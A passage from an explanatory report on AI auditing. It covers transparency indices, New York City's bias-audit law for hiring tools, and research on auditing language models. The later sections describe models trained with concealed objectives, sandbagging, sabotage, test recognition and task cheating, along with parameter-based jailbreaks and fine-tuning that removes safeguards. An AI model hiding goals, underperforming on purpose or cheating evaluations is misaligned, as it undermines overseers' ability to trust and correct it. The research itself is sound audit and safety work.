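For each subject, a source scored 0 if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation.

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They included a developer's report even if it covered none of the seven subjects, but they found outside studies by searching for those subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A published paper about bias will almost never score zero on bias. The comparison shows that detailed outside work exists and that developers' reports are often thin, but not that a typical outsider is more than three times as thorough as a typical developer.

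Outside evaluators were most thorough on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study by prompting a model. They can't learn its training costs or who labelled its data from its responses. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions, and outside evaluators hardly covered the subject. They also concentrate on popular models, especially American ones, so a lesser-known model may get little scrutiny.

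Developers have sometimes stopped reporting things they used to report. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had reported this information before, so difficulty alone can't explain the decline.

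Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Regulation may become a stronger motive as states such as California require disclosure. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, and the study left out evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, which companies may treat differently.

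### Full disclosure is not the same as safety

The main objection to all three projects is that they score what companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true or the products are safe. For example, IBM's near-perfect score included a point for publishing the results of a risk test, on which its model scored 0.85 for discrimination and 0.81 for leaking personal information, with higher scores being better. IBM would have earned the same point with scores of 0.3, because the indicator requires companies to report results but not to achieve good ones. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are also for Granite 3.0, although they were assessing Granite 3.3.

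Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the Agent Index's safety categories. It was also one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. Neither fact shows whether Claude Code is more or less safe than other agents. A complete entry means only that information was available in every category, and agents with a clean record may have attracted less attention.

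Companies can also tailor their reports to the index. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM copied the samples' format. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that did not, partly because some of the facts could come only from the companies themselves. A company can also earn a point by stating that it doesn't have a piece of information and naming the supplier that does, which is fair to the company but still leaves the reader without the information.

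Readers also cannot assume that the published results are right. The co-chairs of Stanford's AI Index, a separate annual survey of the field, warn in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

The stated aim of the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was to encourage companies to share more. The researchers don't claim to measure safety, but there is some evidence that the project does lead companies to share more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they did it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some of them because the researchers had asked. Wan and colleagues have also tried to reduce the credit companies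 get for empty answers, for instance by counting a test as reproducible only if the company releases the test's code and prompts.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a company could cite their index to make inadequate safety measures look respectable, so they publish every entry in full for others to check. Reuel and colleagues address the concern more directly, arguing that disclosure has to come first because nobody can judge the quality of an evaluation without enough information about it. This is a good reason to measure disclosure, but it doesn't make a high score evidence of safety.

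### What a published claim gives an auditor

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks the current enthusiasm for auditing may be premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

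Better disclosure would help by making developers' claims clearer. A vague statement in a system card, such as "tested extensively for misuse", gives an auditor almost nothing to check. Suppose instead that the developer with the biological weapons policy identifies the version tested in its card, reports 4 dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, and says it would not release a model with more than 5. The auditor can ask for the 1,000 conversations, rescore a sample, check that customers received the same version, and search the logs for tests the card omits. If the auditor finds two more dangerous answers, the total rises to 6 and the model fails the company's own standard.

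Seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed thresholds for deciding when a risk was too high or needed more checks. An auditor of the other six would have to find an internal threshold or use one from outside the company. Even if a developer writes its card precisely and honestly, Cotra's second problem remains, because the 1,000 conversations may have been the wrong test.

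## A compulsory audit that few employers published: New York City's hiring law

AI developers mostly choose what to disclose, but in 2021 New York City made some disclosure compulsory for employers that use AI in hiring. Local Law 144 forbids them to screen job applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted the results. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. That autumn, researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

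### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement about whom to hire or promote. The city's rules, included with the law's text in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), define "substantially" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

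Whether a tool needs an audit therefore depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring résumés. The first counts the score for 40% of its decision and three other criteria for 20% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives all four criteria 25%, so it doesn't. Each bank decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

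The law places the duty on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor, because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the rules still let the employer choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that *Outsider Oversight* says has compromised auditors in other fields.

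Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer to offer one.

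The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but notes that the law doesn't specify whether violations accrue per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. Under it, an employer can keep using a tool that strongly favours one group, provided the employer publishes the audit. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published audit as evidence.

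### The impact ratio and what it misses

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't determine whether an employer broke the law.

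The city's rules include an invented example in which an employer uses a tool to choose applicants for interviews. The table shows the group with the lowest selection rate in each comparison.

| Comparison | Lowest selection rate | Highest selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women: 555 of 1,181 (47.0%) | Men: 667 of 1,390 (48.0%) | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black applicants: 170 of 390 (43.6%) | White applicants: 412 of 797 (51.7%) | 0.84 |
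| Both combined | Native American women: 7 of 17 (41.2%) | White men: 215 of 412 (52.2%) | 0.79 |

Only the last ratio falls below 0.8, and it is based on just 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. For this reason, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, while still reporting the group's number of applicants and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the smallest groups often have no ratio. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

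The city's example also mentions 250 applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and leaves them out of the calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such gaps can matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *a* who applied, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. The lower limit assumes the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes it selected them all. For Black applicants in the example, the limits are 170/640 and 420/640. If the white selection rate is held at 51.7%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

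When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where the applicants whose backgrounds were unknown all came from one group. Nobody expects that, but 28% could still have been below 0.8 when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

Even with complete data, a tool can get a perfect impact ratio and still do obvious harm. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 scorers, and 45 of them are men, then 9% of men and 1% of women get interviews. That is a ratio of 0.11, which the audit never calculates. Because employers set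 their own cut-offs, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

The required audit compares applicants only by sex, race and ethnicity, not by age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A tool like that could still get good ratios in New York. The ratios also don't show whether a tool picks capable people, because choosing applicants at random would produce ratios close to 1.0 for every large group.

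### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

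The students found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers broke the law. Some might not use a hiring tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. Others might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. An employer might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Some may have met the notice requirement by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they don't know how many the law covers.

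The employers' replies suggest that many relied on the narrow definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Only a small minority of the employers contacted replied, and companies with something to hide had little reason to do so. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

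The published audits looked reassuring, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers had reason to publish selectively, since a low ratio could help someone sue them and the city's fines were comparatively small. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

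Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and their results look much worse. Of the 116 audits they found in 44 reports, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the contrast comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in the city's example had the same 9-in-386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. The two studies are therefore closer than they appear, although low ratios in real audits probably cluster.

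In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues also found failures that can be identified without guessing whom the law covers. Employers must post the date they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had overwritten the old report with the new one. The law was supposed to make these documents easy to find, but the city keeps no public collection, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for them.

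### What the auditors ran into

Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked under the new law, most of whom provided audits or related services (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Most liked the law's purpose but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed its drafting said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a hiring tool. Clients often began by asking whether they needed an audit. Auditors have a financial interest in the law covering more employers, which is a reason for caution about their complaints over its scope. But public comments on the draft rules also show that industry groups defended the "substantially assist" test and civil society groups asked the city to remove it.

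Auditors also had difficulty getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor said they had to be aggressive with a vendor to get them, and others said that confidentiality agreements were an obstacle. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and a few thought this meant that their tools couldn't be biased. Auditors reported that people in the industry still guessed race or sex from names, which the rules prohibit. One client without any data on gender had assumed a 50/50 split because that roughly matches the national population.

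Auditors also had wide discretion over which records to test. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law doesn't stop an auditor from excluding particular time periods, as long as the report discloses the choice. The law also lets the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what other evidence to collect. Two careful auditors could therefore examine the same tool and report different ratios.

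The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should be. Some helped clients prepare for an audit, some conducted it, some advised on fixing the problems, and some certified that others had done the audit properly. A few thought anyone who gave advice could no longer count as independent, while one argued that working closely with clients produced better data and so a better audit. Early on, some employers had a different department do the audit, although the final rules exclude auditors who work for the employer.

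### How the city enforced it

The law is hard to enforce because it relies heavily on complaints. A job seeker who never receives a notice usually doesn't know that a tool was involved, so the employers that hide the most are the least likely to attract a complaint. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports that the city received two complaints in two years.

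That figure comes from an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in the same group. The auditors also made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line.

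The gap between 1 and 17 suggests that the city was missing problems that an examiner could find. Null compliance is a better excuse for outside researchers, who can't demand to know how an employer makes its decisions, than for a city agency. Wright and colleagues write that Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

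The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under the law, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. In November 2026, WilmerHale advised companies to list any automated hiring tools, pricing software and customer-service chatbots they use.

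So far, these are signs of greater capacity, and the department under Levine has focused much of its early attention on prices and subscriptions. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025. A publicly reported penalty would be better evidence of a change than warnings from law firms, which sell help with compliance.

### Was this audit-washing?

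New York's law is a test of two worries about audits. In 2022, before it took effect, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit-washing". The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using a weak audit to make a product look more trustworthy than it is. The other worry is that companies will capture their auditors, a risk for which Gerchick and colleagues cite *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the auditing field by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini.

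Some of the published audits support this criticism. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another report showed every result as green on a traffic-light display, but the auditor had tested the tool only on artificial data. About 16% of the reports in the collection relied on such test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Like the lottery, random scores tend to produce equal rates for every group, and they provide no information about the tool.

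One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm failed a tool on any point. That could be a sign of capture, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the results private. Other auditors pressed reluctant vendors for data and gave clients bad news. One compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have sent the wrong data.

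Shared audits can mislead without anyone making a false claim. The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their records, as long as each employer that has its own data contributes it. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. This may be legal, but a person applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit describes JetBlue's own hiring.

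Avoidance appears to have been a bigger problem in New York than audit-washing, which occurred mainly in how some vendors and auditors described their results. Most employers published nothing, and one posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software wasn't covered. If employers had regarded these audits as easy publicity, far more of them would have posted one. The audits were also poor advertisements, since more than half of those in the larger collection contained a ratio that a lawyer could use against the employer.

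### The case for a flawed first attempt

An auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly, but said that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". Defenders of the law can point to three things that didn't exist before it.

Gerchick and colleagues have released the results of all 116 audits, and their code, in a form that others can analyse. The collection is almost certainly skewed towards employers with better results, so it can't show how biased hiring tools are in general or whether the law has reduced discrimination. But lawmakers can use it to see in detail how companies respond to each requirement.

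The law also helped to create an auditing profession. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Practising auditors have since proposed common criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), and the audit firm Eticas has built software to automate the required tests. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of Eticas, offers lessons for other cities and states that are writing similar laws. More auditors will not necessarily mean better audits, though, because the profession still has no agreed rule on whether a firm may audit a client it also advises.

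Finally, having a law in place let critics propose specific amendments. Wright and colleagues would apply it to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result, and would have employers send reports in a standard format to a central collection. Gerchick and colleagues would require an employer to register an audit with the city before using the tool. These changes would let the city see which employers had failed to comply, and detecting noncompliance matters just as much for lawmakers now considering compulsory audits of frontier developers.

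Publication would still be risky for employers with poor ratios. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could set a minimum ratio, and note that no federal safe harbour protects employers that publish. But employers could tune a tool to reach a minimum ratio without making it fairer, and a safe harbour could make it harder for applicants to sue over real discrimination. Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

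The law may also have changed behaviour in ways that a count of web pages does not capture. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely among staff. Wright and colleagues, who criticise the law, think it is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. Their best evidence is the handful of employers that claim to have stopped using such tools in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the people who replaced the software made their decisions, which the law does not require anyone to audit.

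## An experiment on access: finding a hidden objective in a language model

New York's auditors could not know how much they had missed, because nobody knew how biased the hiring tools were. To measure how well auditors do, researchers need a system whose fault they already know. Some now plant a fault in an AI model and ask people who haven't been told about it to find it, which they call an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported an influential example in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025).

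### The planted objective and the four teams

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second program that scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The Anthropic researchers gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), which studied an open copy of the model, the researchers trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as that recipes score better if they contain chocolate and that answers in Spanish score better if they mention a colour. They rewarded the model for acting on some of these claims, and it also acted on others. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

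To win, a team had to work out the model's hidden objective. Noticing a symptom of it, such as chocolate in an unlikely recipe, was not enough.

Four teams had up to three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found it. The fourth had only black-box access and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in ways that got around its training not to reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret.

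This result fits the view that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish it. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or worse luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with black-box access. The successful teams also had both the parameters and the data, so their success doesn't show which they needed. The data may have been unusually helpful, because the researchers had taught the model its false beliefs partly through documents that described them. A model that developed a bad objective by accident would have no such documents in its training data.

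The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse a harmless one. It did show that skilled people with good access can sometimes uncover an objective that a model's makers have tried to hide, which was not certain beforehand.

### What each kind of access adds

A year before the game, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need much more than the ability to send prompts. As far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly relied on prompting alone.

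| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | That a failure exists |
| White-box | Use the parameters to calculate which inputs will cause a failure | Rare failures that ordinary prompts miss |
| White-box | Study the model's internal activity | What information the model uses, and sometimes why it fails |
| White-box | Train the model further | Dangerous knowledge that remains behind its refusals |
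| Organisational | Read code, data, documents and internal test results | Where a fault came from and what the developer did about it |

A black-box auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. The auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal might come from a safe model or from a filter around a dangerous one.

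An auditor who has a model's parameters can calculate how a change to the prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, which is far quicker than trial and error. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models whose parameters anyone can download, then found that the attacks also worked on those two closed models.

Further training matters because developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests without necessarily removing the knowledge needed to answer them. Several studies have found that training on a small number of new examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. The developer with the biological weapons policy could therefore report excellent refusal rates for a model that would help anyone who stole it and briefly retrained it.

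Casper and colleagues use flattery to illustrate the value of internal access. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Prompting the chatbot can turn up examples but can never rule the problem out. With internal access, the auditor could check whether the model's activity differs between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for tailoring its answers. But a capable model's activity will almost certainly differ in response to such an obvious detail, and that difference wouldn't show whether the model tailors its answers.

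Organisational access, which the paper calls "outside-the-box", can help an auditor find the cause of a fault. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has seen the company's internal results can also focus on what the company did not test.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works on any model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that auditors need to test the system's behaviour and allow for deeper access when the stakes justify it.

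### The developers' objections

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The risk of theft gives developers a stronger argument for limiting access. If a model's parameters leaked, rivals could copy years of work, and criminals could remove the safeguards.

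The main technical answer is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let auditors send programs to run on it. Auditors could write their tests using a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. But some harmless-looking calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so the developer needs a way to object to a request, and somebody else has to decide whether the objection is fair.

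The same arrangement can help with privacy, because auditors could run tests on personal data without reading or copying it. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers worked much like this, although the researchers could not check the underlying conversations.

Auditors could get unrestricted access by working at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, both standard in financial auditing, would give auditors a reason to keep the developer's secrets. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a bigger risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

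Providing this access costs money. Visits take time, and in 2024 designing an interface flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers was still an open research problem. But access can also save money. A developer may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for training a model further, and an auditor without the developer's code would have to repeat that work.

### Harder games, and agents that play them

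The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran an auditing game on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Sandbagging could lead an evaluator to think a dangerous model was harmless. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe how one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions and some of which did not, and a second team tried to identify the ones that did. According to Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

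The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that black-box methods largely failed because the models imitated weaker ones so closely. Methods that read internal activity did better until the first team gave its models odd behaviours that caused false alarms. Further training was the most powerful tool, and a single example of good performance on the test in question restored a sandbagging model's full ability every time. But it also improved the models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Further training also requires access that outside testers don't always get, which makes this game stronger support for Casper and colleagues than the game with four teams.

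Human experts are few, and each can play a given game only once because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent replayed the hidden-objective game and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10), but pooling them successfully also requires recognising that answer among the wrong ones.

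The agents could win only with interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing them, so their success rate may be lower in other cases.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the test on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They used two methods to train each behaviour into a model and combined each method with two kinds of training against confession. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success, which is a more generous standard than a real audit would use.

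| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Free text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

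This result doesn't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, because the agent often had useful evidence and failed to use it. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to the planted behaviour of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. More capable agents may do better with the same tools. The best black-box tools also required control over the conversation format that an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so "black-box" here means more access than a customer gets.

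Researchers need to check that the models actually show the planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the benchmark's models against criteria fixed in advance, and only 7 showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. Failing to find a behaviour that seldom appears is weak evidence against an auditor. A new method based on further training worked on all seven. *Diff Mining* compared the open copy of the hidden-objective model with its earlier version and found words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs. An outsider could do this only if the developer supplied both versions.

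An audit can also combine an agent with a human reviewer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher who does this job for real releases then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly.

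The agent's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but it obscured this evidence by averaging thousands of results, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A company that automates its audits and reads only the summary could therefore miss evidence of sabotage in its own files. These saboteurs were also easy targets, because nobody had trained them to hide.

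### Models that recognise a test

All these games rely partly on how a model behaves while somebody examines it, and that evidence is weaker if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUC, the measure used for the sepsis model, where random guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

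These figures measure a model's ability to spot a test when asked. A model with this ability may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, and if it does, it may not act on its conclusion. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

If awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, test results can be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests in the earlier calculation provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper bound, however many tests the auditor adds.

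Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several conflicting studies. In some, changing a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested made little difference to its answers. A model might also behave worse in a test because it treats the consequences as unreal.

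For some recent models the effect looks substantial. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave when given the opportunity. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34% of the time. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But an auditor who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line included would have reported a much lower rate of cheating.

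A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written output is a poor guide to whether it has done so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that separated tests from real use in all six models it studied. Researchers can also adjust such signals to make a model behave more as it would in ordinary use. Reading and adjusting these signals both require white-box access, so the case for giving auditors that access grows stronger as models get better at spotting tests.

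Anthropic has this access to its own models and publishes some of what it finds. Its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

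Some evaluators have responded by withholding a verdict. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not publish full results for one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason. Readers learn more from that refusal than from a good score on a test the model had recognised as a test.

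### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

Cheating can spoil measurements of a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

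The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

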